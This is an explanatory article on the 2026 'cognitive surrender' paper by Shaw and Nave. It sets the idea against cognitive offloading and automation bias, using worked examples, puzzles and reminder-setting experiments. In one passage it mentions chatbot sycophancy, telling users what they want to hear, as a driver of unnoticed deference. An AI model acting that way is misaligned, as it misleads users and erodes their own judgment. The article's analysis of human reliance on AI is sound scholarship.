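# Cognitive surrender to AI, and how it differs from cognitive offloading and automation bias

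## The January 2026 paper and the two older ideas it builds on

Cognitive surrender means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces one's own thinking. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026) proposed the term in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* to describe what they see as something new in how people reason. Two older terms describe related behavior. Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid, such as a list or a calculator, to reduce the mental work a task demands. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of searching for information and checking it.

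A restaurant bill can illustrate all three. Suppose Ana has eaten with three friends and has to work out what each person owes. If she decides that whoever drank the wine should pay for it, adds up the prices on a calculator, and checks that the totals look plausible, she is offloading only the addition. Now suppose she pays by phone, and the payment app wrongly warns her that the bill already includes service. She shows automation bias if she trusts the app and leaves no tip without looking at the printed bill in front of her, which lists service as extra. Shaw and Nave would call it surrender if she instead photographed the bill, asked a chatbot who owes what, and read out its answer without thinking about the wine or whether an equal split would be fair. If a friend then asked why he owed $43, she could only read him the chatbot's reply.

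The chatbot may well have divided the bill correctly. Ana's use of the chatbot differs from her use of the calculator in how much she thought. Nobody else at the table can see that difference, which accounts for much of the difficulty in studying surrender.

### The paper and its authors

Both authors worked at the Wharton School, the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, when they wrote the paper. Nave is an associate professor of marketing there. He trained as an electrical engineer and then earned a doctorate in computation and neural systems, according to the Wharton School's page *Gideon Nave*. Shaw was a postdoctoral researcher working with Nave. He is now an assistant professor at King's Business School in London, with a visiting position at Wharton, according to the Wharton School's page *Steven Shaw*.

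Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own outlet, that the ability to outsource thinking itself had not really been studied. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), he also traced the idea to emails from students, which had lost their mistakes and personality to the point where writing to a student he knew felt like writing to a chatbot. Nave added that a changed email shows only the output, so they wanted a theory and laboratory experiments to learn what had happened to the student's attention, memory or reasoning.

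*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, by Shaw and Nave, is a working paper, a manuscript that researchers circulate before a journal has accepted it. The manuscript and its record on SSRN, a repository for social science manuscripts, are both dated 11 January 2026. The paper is also on PsyArXiv, a similar repository for psychology. No journal version appears to have followed. In November 2026 the Wharton School still listed the paper without a journal, although it named journals for other 2026 articles by Shaw. No revised manuscript has come to light either, but authors can replace a posted file with little notice.

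Press coverage came months after the paper. Ars Technica ran *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* on 3 April, the Capitol Forum held a call with the authors on 7 April, and PsyPost published *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* at the end of the month. Wharton Executive Education (2026) published a plain summary for managers in May. In June, The Next Web published *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, which correctly dated the study to January and discussed it alongside Business Insider's reporting on people who ask chatbots whether to leave a job or how to handle a friend.

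The paper presents a theory and three experiments, which had a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. Each trial was one puzzle given to one person. Shaw and Nave preregistered the experiments, which means they recorded their hypotheses and planned analyses beforehand. Both the theory and the choice of puzzles come from older work on fast and slow thinking.

### Fast and slow thinking

The paper's title plays on *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, the 2011 book in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman gave dual-process theory its best-known form. In this theory, people reach judgments through two kinds of process. System 1 is fast, intuitive and nearly effortless, while System 2 is slow, deliberate and tiring. On the call with the Capitol Forum, Nave illustrated System 1 with adding two and two and recognizing at once that a face is angry, and System 2 with multiplying 1,347 by 12. Most adults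 can do that multiplication, but not alongside another effortful task, and many would not bother without an incentive such as the $100 Nave suggested.

A failure to deliberate often has little to do with ability. Someone who is good at arithmetic can still rely on first impressions all day. Dual-process theorists separate the capacity for System 2 thinking from the disposition to use it. Psychologists measure part of that disposition with a questionnaire on need for cognition, which is how much a person tends to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking.

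The distinction between fast and slow thinking predates Kahneman. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which reviews the theory as background for work on AI, traces earlier versions to Seymour Epstein, who in 1994 distinguished a rational system from an experiential one, and to Steven Sloman, who in 1996 distinguished reasoning by association from reasoning by rules. Jonathan Evans's 2006 heuristic-analytic theory is probably the most useful version for studying chatbots, because it specifies when slow thinking starts. In this theory, people answer from System 1 by default and deliberate only when they detect a conflict or feel uncertain, for instance because their first answer clashes with a fact in the question. They then either keep that answer or override it. If they don't notice a conflict, they give the intuitive answer without any sense of having skipped anything.

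*Thinking Twice* (2026), a paper on nudging people to reflect when they make decisions with generative AI, gives a slightly more detailed account. A single question can bring up several intuitions at different speeds; a stereotype, for example, usually comes to mind before a statistic. When people notice that their intuitions conflict, they can deliberate by setting the first answer aside and considering the problem afresh (decoupling) or by looking for reasons to keep that answer (rationalization). Getting people to think harder therefore does not guarantee that they will change their answer.

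Psychologists dispute whether the mind divides in this way. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 2011 that intuitive and deliberate judgments rest on common principles. When De Neys discussed the state of the theory in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), the journal treated the article as controversial and printed it with commentaries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* takes the moderate view that the two systems remain a useful organizing metaphor as long as nobody mistakes them for sharply bounded parts of the mind.

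### A puzzle with a tempting wrong answer

Researchers often use the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), a set of short puzzles that Shane Frederick published in 2005, to tell the two kinds of thinking apart in experiments. In the most famous puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

Ten cents comes to mind at once, and it is wrong. If the ball cost ten cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. To get the right answer, call the price of the ball *x*. The bat then costs *x* + 1.00, and the two together give

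*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and *x* = 0.05.

The ball costs five cents and the bat $1.05.

The puzzle requires only school arithmetic, and checking the tempting answer takes a few seconds. But people may not feel any need to check, because ten cents seems a reasonable price for a ball. The puzzle is useful to experimenters because the answer suggests how a person reached it. Somebody who writes "ten cents" presumably went with intuition, while somebody who writes "five cents" presumably stopped to think. Shaw told the Capitol Forum that participants in classic studies get about half of seven such puzzles right, and that their answers are generally either the tempting one or the correct one.

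That inference is uncertain, because a few people see the right answer immediately and many have seen the bat-and-ball problem before. In 2022, Nave and a colleague, Manfredi, reworded the puzzles to reduce the effect of familiarity, and Shaw and Nave adapted their seven items from that set. Participants typed their answers, so nobody could recognize the right one in a list.

Earlier work with the CRT also showed two ways to change how much people deliberate. A deadline lowers scores because it leaves less time to question the first answer, and paying for correct answers raises them. Shaw and Nave used both methods, combining payment with immediate feedback, to see what would happen when participants could also ask a chatbot.

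### Where the chatbot fits in

Shaw and Nave's main objection to dual-process theory is that it places all thinking inside the brain. When Ana asks a chatbot who owes what, she gets an answer that neither her intuition nor her deliberation produced, and a theory with two internal systems does not obviously account for it. Shaw and Nave therefore add a System 3, their name for reasoning that AI does outside the brain, and call the expanded theory Tri-System Theory.

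Nave told the Capitol Forum that a chatbot combines qualities the older theory keeps apart. Its answers seem analytical, as if they came from slow thinking, yet getting them takes hardly more effort than a gut reaction. If people think harder only when something seems off, a fluent and confident answer may not prompt them to. This proposed mechanism is plausible, but a person's answer to a puzzle does not by itself show whether anything seemed off to them.

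The criticism of confining thought to the brain also applies more to dual-process theory than to the study of the mind in general. Daniel Wegner wrote in 1987 about transactive memory, the way people in a group rely on one another to remember things, and the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend into the objects a person uses. Shaw and Nave cite both as ideas they extend, but they take the most care to distinguish surrender from offloading and automation bias.

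### Cognitive offloading

Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert set out the framework for this idea in their 2016 article "Cognitive Offloading". People offload remembering to a shopping list, arithmetic to a calculator, and finding the way to satellite navigation. Shaw and Nave describe offloading as strategic and limited to a discrete task, with the person choosing what to hand over and continuing to reason about the rest. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users and builds on Risko and Gilbert's framework, repeats the contrast in much the same terms. But offloading can also be defined broadly as using any outside aid to reduce mental work, whether or not the person keeps thinking. Ana's request to the chatbot would then count as offloading too, and surrender would be one kind of offloading. Whether the new term describes something that existing terms don't cover therefore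 depends partly on which definition one uses.

### Automation bias

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka discussed this idea in a 1996 book chapter, "Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids: Made for Each Other?". Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into two kinds. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as Ana did when she believed the app and left no tip. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Ana would have made an omission error if the restaurant had charged twice for the wine and she had overlooked it because the app showed no warning. Shaw and Nave argue that automation bias concerns specific errors of these two kinds, whereas surrender describes a broader habit of dependence. They have a point, since counting errors leaves out the cases where the aid was right and the person did not check. But the tendency to let advice replace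 one's own checking is present in those cases too, even though no mistake results.

### Percentage points and odds ratios

Experiments on all three ideas report their results in two measures that are easy to misread. One is the percentage point, which is the difference between two percentages. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, but a relative increase of 25%. The Next Web wrongly reported that people with AI help were 11.7% more confident. Shaw and Nave had found a difference of 11.7 percentage points, from 65.3% to 77.0%, which is a relative increase of about 18%.

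An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. The odds are the chance that the outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of one group solve a puzzle, their odds are 0.5/0.5, or 1. If 80% of a second group solve it, their odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4, and the odds ratio is 4. But the second group is only 1.6 times as likely to succeed, so large odds ratios tend to sound more dramatic than the percentages behind them. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means the second group has lower odds.

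## How Shaw and Nave define cognitive surrender

Cognitive surrender is one part of Tri-System Theory, so its meaning depends on what Shaw and Nave count as System 3. They give System 3 four properties. It is external, because it runs on computers outside the nervous system, where people cannot observe it by introspection. It is automated, because algorithms do the pattern recognition, prediction and summarizing. It is data-driven, so its accuracy depends on its data, including their gaps and biases. It is also dynamic, because it responds to the person and the surroundings in real time.

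These four properties cover much more than chatbots. Shaw and Nave's own examples of handing reasoning to machines include following Google Maps and accepting a dating app's match. A pocket calculator is external and automated, but it presumably doesn't qualify because it isn't trained on data. A well-informed friend doesn't qualify either, because friends are not automated. None of the properties concerns how carefully a person uses the system, so satellite navigation has all four whether the driver reads every road sign or follows the directions without paying attention.

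The paper also describes well-trained System 3 as capable of neutral, nonpartisan and emotion-free output. When the host of a Capitol Forum call asked how anyone could know that a system was well trained, Nave conceded that no one could. Shaw replied that System 3 refers to the technology in general rather than to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and that suitable training could in principle remove political bias. That part of the description is therefore an ideal, whereas the experiments used an ordinary ChatGPT model.

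Shaw and Nave insist that System 3 is literally a cognitive agent, not a metaphor, but their account of surrender requires only that an outside answer can change a person's own thinking. They suggest that a ready-made answer could arrive before the person has formed an intuition, or make deliberation seem unnecessary. An answer that is confusing or contradicts the person's expectations may instead prompt them to deliberate.

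### Six routes from question to answer

The theory distinguishes six routes that a person can take from a question to an answer.

| Route | Order of steps |
|---|---|
| Intuition | Question → System 1 → answer |
| Deliberation | Question → System 1 → conflict or uncertainty → System 2 → answer |
| Cognitive offloading | Question → System 1 or 2 → help from System 3 → System 1 or 2 → answer |
| Cognitive surrender | Question → System 1 (briefly) → System 3 → System 1 (optional) → answer |
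| Autopilot | Question → System 3 → answer |
| Recursive or hybrid routes | Loops and combinations, such as checking an AI's answer before adopting it |

Intuition and deliberation come straight from dual-process theory. The bat-and-ball puzzle can show how offloading, surrender and autopilot differ.

Suppose Ana offloads. She notices that the intuitive answer, ten cents, is wrong, so she writes an equation for the two prices and asks a chatbot to solve it. It returns 0.05. She adds five cents to $1.05, sees that the total is right, and gives her answer. The chatbot did the algebra, but Ana set up the equation and checked the solution against the puzzle. If the chatbot had replied 0.10, her total would have been $1.20 and she would have caught the mistake.

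If she surrenders, she reads the puzzle, registers that it is something about prices, and pastes the question into the chatbot. It replies that the ball costs ten cents and adds a line of explanation. That sounds right to her, so she types it in. Her reasoning stopped just after she read the question. Her feeling that the reply sounds right is the optional System 1 step near the end of the route, where she reacts to the answer without testing it. This reaction is especially unhelpful here because the chatbot's wrong answer is also the one her intuition would have suggested.

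On autopilot, Ana copies the puzzle into the chatbot without reading it and pastes back whatever it replies. She never starts reasoning about the puzzle, so her reasoning cannot drop out partway. A minute later, she could not say that the puzzle involved a bat. On this point, Shaw and Nave cite a 2024 article by Chiriatti and colleagues, which had already proposed calling human–AI interaction "System 0".

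The theory lists surrender and autopilot as separate routes, but both involve adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny. The only difference is that a person who surrenders briefly reads the problem first. Someone who pasted a puzzle into the AI without reading it would give the same answer as someone who read it and gave up at once.

The hybrid category includes checking an answer and then adopting it, overriding the AI, and thinking up reasons for an answer after accepting it. It also includes a slow change in a person's intuitions after long exposure to AI, which a single session of puzzles could not reveal. The category is so broad that almost any sequence of thoughts fits the theory somewhere, which makes the list of routes hard to refute. The line between hybrid routes and offloading is also unclear. If Ana asks the chatbot the whole question, doubts its answer and works out five cents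 for herself, she has overridden System 3. That is a hybrid route on the list, but Shaw and Nave scored such trials as offloading.

Shaw and Nave based their classification of the six routes on argument. Their experiments recorded whether people opened the chatbot and what they answered, so the route between those two steps is an inference.

### An act, a state, a tendency or a disposition

In their abstract, Shaw and Nave define surrender as adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny. That describes a single act, something Ana does with one bill on one evening. Elsewhere they word the idea differently, in ways that change its meaning.

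In their introduction, Shaw and Nave write that the person who surrenders "no longer constructs an answer" and adopts one from an external system. This is also an act, but the description doesn't mention whether the person scrutinizes the answer. Under it, Ana would surrender even if she checked every line of the chatbot's division, because she did not construct the answer. A little later, they describe surrender as a state in which AI outputs take the place of judgment. In the sentence that begins "We define", they call it a "behavioral and motivational tendency" to leave judgment, effort and responsibility to the AI, especially when its answers are fluent, confident or easy to get. When they contrast surrender with automation bias, they call it "a broader disposition of epistemic dependence", which roughly means a lasting readiness to rely on AI for what one believes.

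The wordings also disagree about how much thinking remains. Minimal scrutiny is still some scrutiny, whereas another passage has people stop deliberating altogether.

Later descriptions have mostly presented cognitive surrender as an act. Shaw told Dan Loney, in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, that people can surrender their thoughts to AI and "let it think for them". The Next Web used nearly the same phrase in its June headline. Other researchers have broadened the term. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of generative AI and math problems, uses it to cover both adoption with minimal scrutiny and loss of control over problem-solving. The study interprets a pattern across a large population of students as surrender, although researchers can find such a pattern without observing individual students accept answers.

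An observer can see all, or at least most, of an act in one trial. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer and Ana submits it, she has adopted that answer, although the observer can only guess how much she scrutinized it. One trial can't show that she is disposed to surrender, because she may have copied the answer only because it was late and her friends were about to leave. To establish a disposition, one would want to see her surrender repeatedly, with different kinds of question and on different days, and more readily than other people in the same situations. Seven similar puzzles in one sitting are better evidence than one, but they cannot show whether someone who copies an answer about a bat and a ball would also let a chatbot choose her pension plan.

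The puzzles also don't test whether people defer responsibility, which is part of the formal definition. Ana defers responsibility if she tells the friend who owes $43 to take it up with the chatbot, but someone who answers "ten cents" in a survey has no occasion to accept or refuse responsibility.

Shaw and Nave use "surrender" for both an act and the tendency behind it. This ambiguity affects their argument, because the broad wording helps to distinguish surrender from automation bias, while their experiments count individual answers. Psychologists often use one word in both senses, as with aggression, usually with little harm.

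### Does the person have to be unaware?

In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave describes surrender as the moment when AI makes the decision and the person adopts it "without recognizing the transfer has occurred". Taken literally, this makes unawareness part of the definition, so knowingly letting a chatbot decide would not count as surrender.

Shaw and Nave are more cautious in the paper itself, writing that users may not know when or why they have deferred, and may come to believe that the AI's reasoning is their own. Shaw told PsyPost that users "often slip into cognitive surrender without realizing", which he attributed to how engaging chatbots are and to their sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The words "may" and "often" leave open the possibility that some users know they are deferring.

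On the call with the Capitol Forum, Nave also spoke of deliberate surrender, arguing that policy should leave alone people who want to surrender, have no problem with it and will take responsibility. Such people do not fit his statement to Wharton Executive Education, because they recognize the transfer. They do not quite fit the paper's formal definition either, because they give up judgment and effort but keep responsibility. On the same call, Shaw described a gradual slide in which someone delegates code to an AI, finds that it works well, and begins to rely on AI for other things without noticing that they have stopped thinking them through.

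Margaret-Anne Storey, a software engineering researcher at the University of Victoria, explicitly says that surrender can be intentional. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) applies cognitive surrender to programming teams. Programmers have long used "technical debt" for the extra work that messy code creates later. Storey adds cognitive debt, which builds up as a team loses its shared understanding of how its software works, and intent debt, which builds up when nobody records what the software is for or why the team designed it that way.

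Storey's main example comes from an entrepreneurship course she taught, where student teams had one semester to build a product. By the eighth week, one team could hardly make a simple change without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey looked into it with them, she found that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

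Storey argues that surrender leads to cognitive debt. A programmer who writes even bad code has to form some idea of what it does, whereas one who accepts code from an AI can skip that step. A team may choose to skip it, as a start-up may choose to ship messy code to get customers' reactions sooner. But in her view the debt still builds up unnoticed, and the team discovers what it no longer understands only when it needs to understand it. One warning sign is that a programmer's change has an unexpected result. She recommends, among other things, that team members regularly explain to one another code they did not write.

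Her account separates awareness of the choice from awareness of its harm. The students could have known that they were accepting code they had not studied without realizing how little they understood by week eight. This seems a better description than Nave's. Ana knows that she asked a chatbot about the bill, but she may not notice that she never considered whether an equal split was fair, or that she could not defend the result.

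Storey supports her claims with a teaching experience and an argument, but she does not measure surrender or debt. She explains why teams overlook the problem by citing Shaw and Nave's finding that AI raised people's confidence. That finding could plausibly extend to teams, but being confident in an answer to a puzzle differs from believing that one understands a large program.

Researchers can't tell from people's answers alone whether they were aware of surrendering. They would have to ask people afterward whose reasoning they had relied on and compare their replies with what they did. The main text of Shaw and Nave's paper reports confidence ratings but no such question, so it makes sense to treat unawareness as common in surrender but not required.

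### When surrender is rational

Shaw and Nave state that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational". If an AI is statistically better than a person at a task, deferring to it may be the best policy. Their examples are risk assessment, problems that involve probabilities, and questions that require a lot of data. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that turning off thought can be good in many instances, but not in high-stakes settings such as education and health care.

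Nave told the Capitol Forum that it makes sense to surrender if the AI is right. Ana cannot apply that rule without already knowing the answer. At most, she can judge how often she and the chatbot are each right about questions of this kind.

Philosophers have studied this problem as epistemic deference, which means believing something because a trusted source says so, without working it out yourself. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) sets out the case for what he calls AI preemptionism, the view that a reliable AI's output should replace a person's own reasons instead of being added to them. The main support for this view is the track-record argument that if a source reliably does better than you, mixing in your own judgment will make you less accurate.

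Suppose the chatbot splits 95 out of 100 bills correctly, and Ana, working alone, gets 70 right. If she always adopts its answer, she is right 95 times. If she works out every bill herself and tosses a coin whenever she and the chatbot disagree, she can expect to be right 82 or 83 times, halfway between 70 and 95, so the extra thinking makes her less accurate. She can beat 95 only if she has some way to tell which disagreements are the chatbot's mistakes.

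Sometimes she does have one, perhaps because a friend left before dessert and she forgot to tell the chatbot. Lange rejects preemptionism partly because a layperson can have a reason that even a very reliable source lacks, and because users who know an AI performs well may assume it has already considered everything they know. He also worries that people who replace their own reasons with an unexplained verdict come to depend on a source they don't understand, as when a doctor drops her own reasoning in favor of an opaque system's diagnosis.

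A further objection is that AI systems lack the hesitation and self-doubt that might warn people of a human expert's mistake. This objection applies more to a program that only labels X-rays than to a chatbot, which can write out its reasoning and admit uncertainty. But *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that written reasoning itself encourages people to see the chatbot as superior and defer to it.

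Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as one weighty reason among their own. He still recommends deferring by default, and gives four grounds for holding back:

- the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

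The first of these would apply to the slide Shaw described, from relying on AI for code to relying on it for mental health, because good results when building a website are poor evidence that its advice on depression is good.

Lange's proposal also exposes what is probably the largest gap in the definition of surrender, which is that "minimal scrutiny" does not specify whether it means scrutiny of the answer or of the tool. Suppose Ana has tried the chatbot on fifty old bills and found no mistakes. At the restaurant she considers whether anything about this bill is unusual, decides that it is not, and reads out the chatbot's answer without checking it. She has hardly scrutinized the answer, but she has scrutinized the chatbot thoroughly. Similarly, few people redo a calculator's long division by hand, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* uses the calculator as an everyday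 case of granting a machine authority over one's own calculations. Yet the calculator is Shaw and Nave's standard example of offloading, so lack of checking cannot be the whole difference between offloading and surrender. How much the person hands over must matter as well, and so, presumably, must their grounds for trusting the tool.

Rational deference can still have drawbacks. Shaw told PsyPost that surrender may improve both speed and accuracy, but that it ties people's decisions to the AI and shifts agency to it. Ana might be sensible to defer on each bill, yet be unable to divide one herself in a year. The track-record argument is only about whether today's answer is right, so it doesn't cover that loss.

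### Predicted signs and favorable conditions

Shaw and Nave expect surrender to have observable signs. They predict that people who surrender will accept the AI's advice without critical analysis, seldom override it, give shorter justifications for their answers, and be overconfident even when wrong.

Each of these signs is ambiguous on its own. Careful users will also rarely override an accurate chatbot, because they will find nothing to change when they check its answers. High confidence is reasonable if the answers are good, and is inflated only when it exceeds a person's actual success. Short justifications would be more revealing, since Ana would struggle to explain a way of splitting the bill that she never thought about. The paper's main text reports override rates and confidence but no measure of justifications. A low override rate is informative only when the AI is wrong and the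 person could have found out, so the experiments included planted errors.

Shaw and Nave also list conditions that should make surrender more likely: time pressure, complex tasks, little knowledge of the subject, high trust in AI, and a wish to avoid effort. They add that the AI's apparent authority, the format and fluency of its answers, and people's opinion of their own reasoning probably matter. Their experiments covered only some of these factors. They imposed a time limit in one experiment and used questionnaires to measure trust in AI and need for cognition. They did not vary how fluent or confident the chatbot sounded, although their formal definition specifically mentions both.

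Several of these conditions are also good reasons to defer. Lange notes that preemptionism is most attractive when a layperson has no reasons of their own, which is much the same as knowing little about the subject. A person who knows nothing about tax law may gain more than an accountant would from adopting a reliable chatbot's answer, but is also less likely to notice when the answer is wrong.

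## Experiments on cognitive offloading: how people decide to use an aid

Shaw and Nave call offloading strategic, which implies that people consider how much an aid will help them before they use it. Psychologists were studying that decision long before chatbots existed, mostly by offering people reminders, and their results only partly support this description.

Risko and Gilbert (2016) define cognitive offloading as any physical action that makes a task less mentally demanding by changing how much information the person has to process. Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022) repeat this definition in their review *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*. It doesn't mention strategy, so it covers offloading that involves no real decision. For example, tilting your head to look at a crooked picture counts because it saves you from rotating the picture in your mind, though few people plan to do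 it.

Their account of how people choose a strategy is metacognitive, which means that people's judgments of their own minds play a central part. Suppose Ana has to collect a parcel after work and wonders whether to set an alert on her phone. She can weigh the bother of setting it against the effort of keeping the parcel in mind and the chance that she will forget. But she has to estimate that chance from her belief about how good her memory is, and if the belief is wrong, she can weigh everything sensibly and still choose badly.

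Gilbert had already studied such choices in 2015 with an online game. Players dragged numbered circles to the bottom of a box in sequence, but had to remember to drag certain circles to a different side. They could rely on memory, or set reminders by moving those circles next to the correct side at the start. Players set reminders much more often when they had three exceptions to remember than when they had one, and more often when arithmetic questions interrupted them. Players who had to rely on memory made more mistakes under those same conditions, so people offloaded more when memory alone was less reliable. In a similar study by Redshaw and colleagues, children aged 11 and over behaved like the adults. Those under nine set as many reminders for one item as for three, even though they knew that three were harder to remember.

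### The price of a reminder

These results show that people respond to difficulty, but not whether they set the right number of reminders. Gilbert, Bird and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Optimal Use of Reminders* by giving players fewer points when they used reminders. Each round had 25 circles, and ten of these briefly appeared in the color of the side they belonged to before turning yellow like the rest. Players earned 10 points for each special circle they moved to the correct side from memory, but only 1 to 9 points, depending on the round, if they used reminders. They chose between the two methods in nine rounds, one for each value from 1 to 9. In eight other rounds they had to use one method or the other, which showed how accurate they were with each.

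The best choice follows from those accuracies. Players forgot about 45% of the special circles when they relied on memory and about 5% when they used reminders, so they got roughly 55% and 95% right. Memory therefore earned an average of 0.55 × 10 = 5.5 points per special circle. Reminders at a price of *p* points earned 0.95 × *p*. The two methods pay the same when

*p* = (10 × 0.55) / 0.95 ≈ 5.8.

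At 5 points, a player using reminders earns only 4.75 per circle and should rely on memory. At 6 points, the player earns 5.7 with reminders and should use them. The researchers calculated the break-even value, at which both strategies earn the same, separately for each person because it depends on how good their memory is. Using reminders at 6 points is a mistake for someone who remembers 80% of the circles unaided (break-even about 8.4) but correct for someone who remembers 40% (about 4.2).

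The researchers then estimated the point value at which each person switched to reminders, and called the gap between this and the break-even value the reminder bias. In all of the 2020 experiments, people used reminders when memory would have earned them more. Later studies with the game also found this bias, though its size varied. It averaged 0.52 points among the 600 people in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, and 1.60 points in the untrained group that Ngai and Gilbert (2026) tested for *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*. That group switched at 5.06 points, although its break-even value averaged 6.66. A typical member, who got 65% right from memory and 97% with reminders, would earn about a tenth less with reminders than from memory when reminded items were worth 6 points each, and about a quarter less when they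 were worth 5.

In the second of the 2020 experiments, some players were told before choosing which method would probably earn them more. This advice removed the bias, and as a group they no longer used too many reminders. The difference from players without advice was 0.55 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. But the advice both corrected any wrong belief about memory and spared people the multiplication, so the result does not show which of these had caused the bias.

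### Wrong beliefs, effort and habit

Most players in these studies underestimated their own memory, which would explain why they used too many reminders. The third 2020 experiment tested this by changing players' confidence. It gave them either easy or hard practice rounds, and feedback that described the same level of performance in either encouraging or discouraging terms. Neither change affected how well players remembered, but those who became more confident set fewer reminders. Confidence could not be the whole explanation, however. Players who had both easy practice and encouragement came to overestimate their memory, which should have led them to use too few reminders, but they still used too many.

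Correcting people's beliefs has also had mixed results. In *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, Engeler and Gilbert (2020) asked half of their 116 participants to predict their score before each of nine practice rounds, and told them afterward how far off they were. The other half underestimated their unaided accuracy by almost 15 percentage points, whereas the trained half were off by less than one. Yet the trained half had a reminder bias of 1.64 points, compared with 1.16 for the others. Ngai and Gilbert had more success with only five practice rounds. In their first experiment, with 164 participants, training cut the bias from 1.60 points to 0.81. They confirmed the effect in a second experiment with 416 participants, and found that making predictions without feedback did not help.

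The difference may be due to how players were paid. Engeler and Gilbert paid everyone a flat $7.50, so players lost no money by taking the easier method, while Ngai and Gilbert gave a £1 bonus to the top half of scorers. But Ngai and Gilbert also redesigned the game to measure the bias more precisely, and either change could have mattered.

The statistical link between low confidence and reminders is also uncertain. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity* reports a correlation of −0.2 between people's reminder bias and how far they overestimate their memory. Ngai and Gilbert reject this kind of correlation in their own data because both measures are calculated from a person's unaided score. Someone who does well by chance in the memory-only rounds will look both more underconfident and more prone to excess reminders, even if the two are unrelated. When they allowed for each person's break-even point,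 low confidence still went with more reminders in the untrained group. But Richmond, Burnett and colleagues, in *Individual Differences in Prospective and Retrospective Memory Offloading*, found no sign among 208 students that underconfident people offloaded more often. Grinschgl and colleagues, in a study that Ngai and Gilbert discuss, used fake scores to change people's confidence in their memory and saw no change in how much they offloaded when copying a pattern. Wrong beliefs about memory probably account for some of the excess offloading, and more in some tasks than in others.

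People also seem to set too many reminders partly to avoid mental effort. If they did so only because they misjudge their memory, paying them for the points they score should make no difference, since they would already believe they were choosing the better method. Sachdeva and Gilbert found that payment reduced the bias toward reminders but did not eliminate it.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a formal version of this argument for AI advice. Let *a* be the chance that the AI is right and *h* the chance that the person would be right alone. A correct answer earns a reward *r*, a wrong one costs a penalty *w*, and working the problem out costs effort worth *e*. Accepting the AI's answer is then the better choice whenever

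*a* ≥ *h* − *e* / (*r* + *w*).

Suppose a correct split of the restaurant bill is worth $6 to Ana, a wrong one costs her $4 in embarrassment, and she would pay $1 to avoid the arithmetic. Being right is worth $10 more to her than being wrong, so she would give up ten percentage points of accuracy to avoid the effort. If she would get the bill right 80% of the time, she should accept a chatbot's answer as long as it is right at least 70% of the time. If the stakes were ten times higher and the effort were the same, the chatbot would have to be right at least 79% of the time. This fits Sachdeva and Gilbert's result, since payment raises the stakes without changing the effort.

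It also complicates the criticism that people use too many reminders. *Framing cognitive offloading in terms of gains or losses* defines the best use of an aid as the one that balances all its benefits and drawbacks, including time and effort, but the break-even value in the circle game counts only points. A player who gives up half a point per circle for an easier round may be choosing reasonably. This defense is weaker for the players who stopped overusing reminders as soon as someone told them which method would earn more points, because they evidently did not mind the effort that much.

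Habit also affects whether people use an aid. Scarampi and Gilbert made some players use reminders in the first half of a session and made others rely on memory. When everyone could choose in the second half, people tended to stay with the method they had been made to use.

Offloading is therefore strategic in that people do more of it when a task gets harder or the aid takes less effort to use, but their choices are often not well judged. "Deliberate" describes an ideal case that people approach to varying degrees. The circle game may even overstate how deliberately people offload, because it pauses before each choice round so they can choose a method, while Ana gets no such prompt when she reaches for her phone.

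### What people remember afterward

Offloading can also weaken memory, which people don't consider when they choose whether to offload. In 2021, Sandra Grinschgl, Frank Papenmeier and Hauke Meyerhoff published three experiments in which people copied a pattern of colored squares and could look back at the original as often as they liked instead of memorizing it. When the researchers made looking back less convenient, people did it less and copied less well, but they remembered the patterns better in a surprise test. Among people who chose how often to look back, offloading more still weakened memory even when they had been warned about the test. But people who had to look back as much as possible, and who knew a test was coming, remembered almost as well as those who had offloaded less, so using the aid did not stop them from learning when they were trying to.

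Offloading one thing can help people remember another. Storm and Stone had participants study a list of words, told them whether to save the file, and then gave them a second list. People recalled more of the second list if they had saved the first, but only if saving was reliable. Richmond and colleagues describe the benefit as coming from attention that people no longer have to give the saved list.

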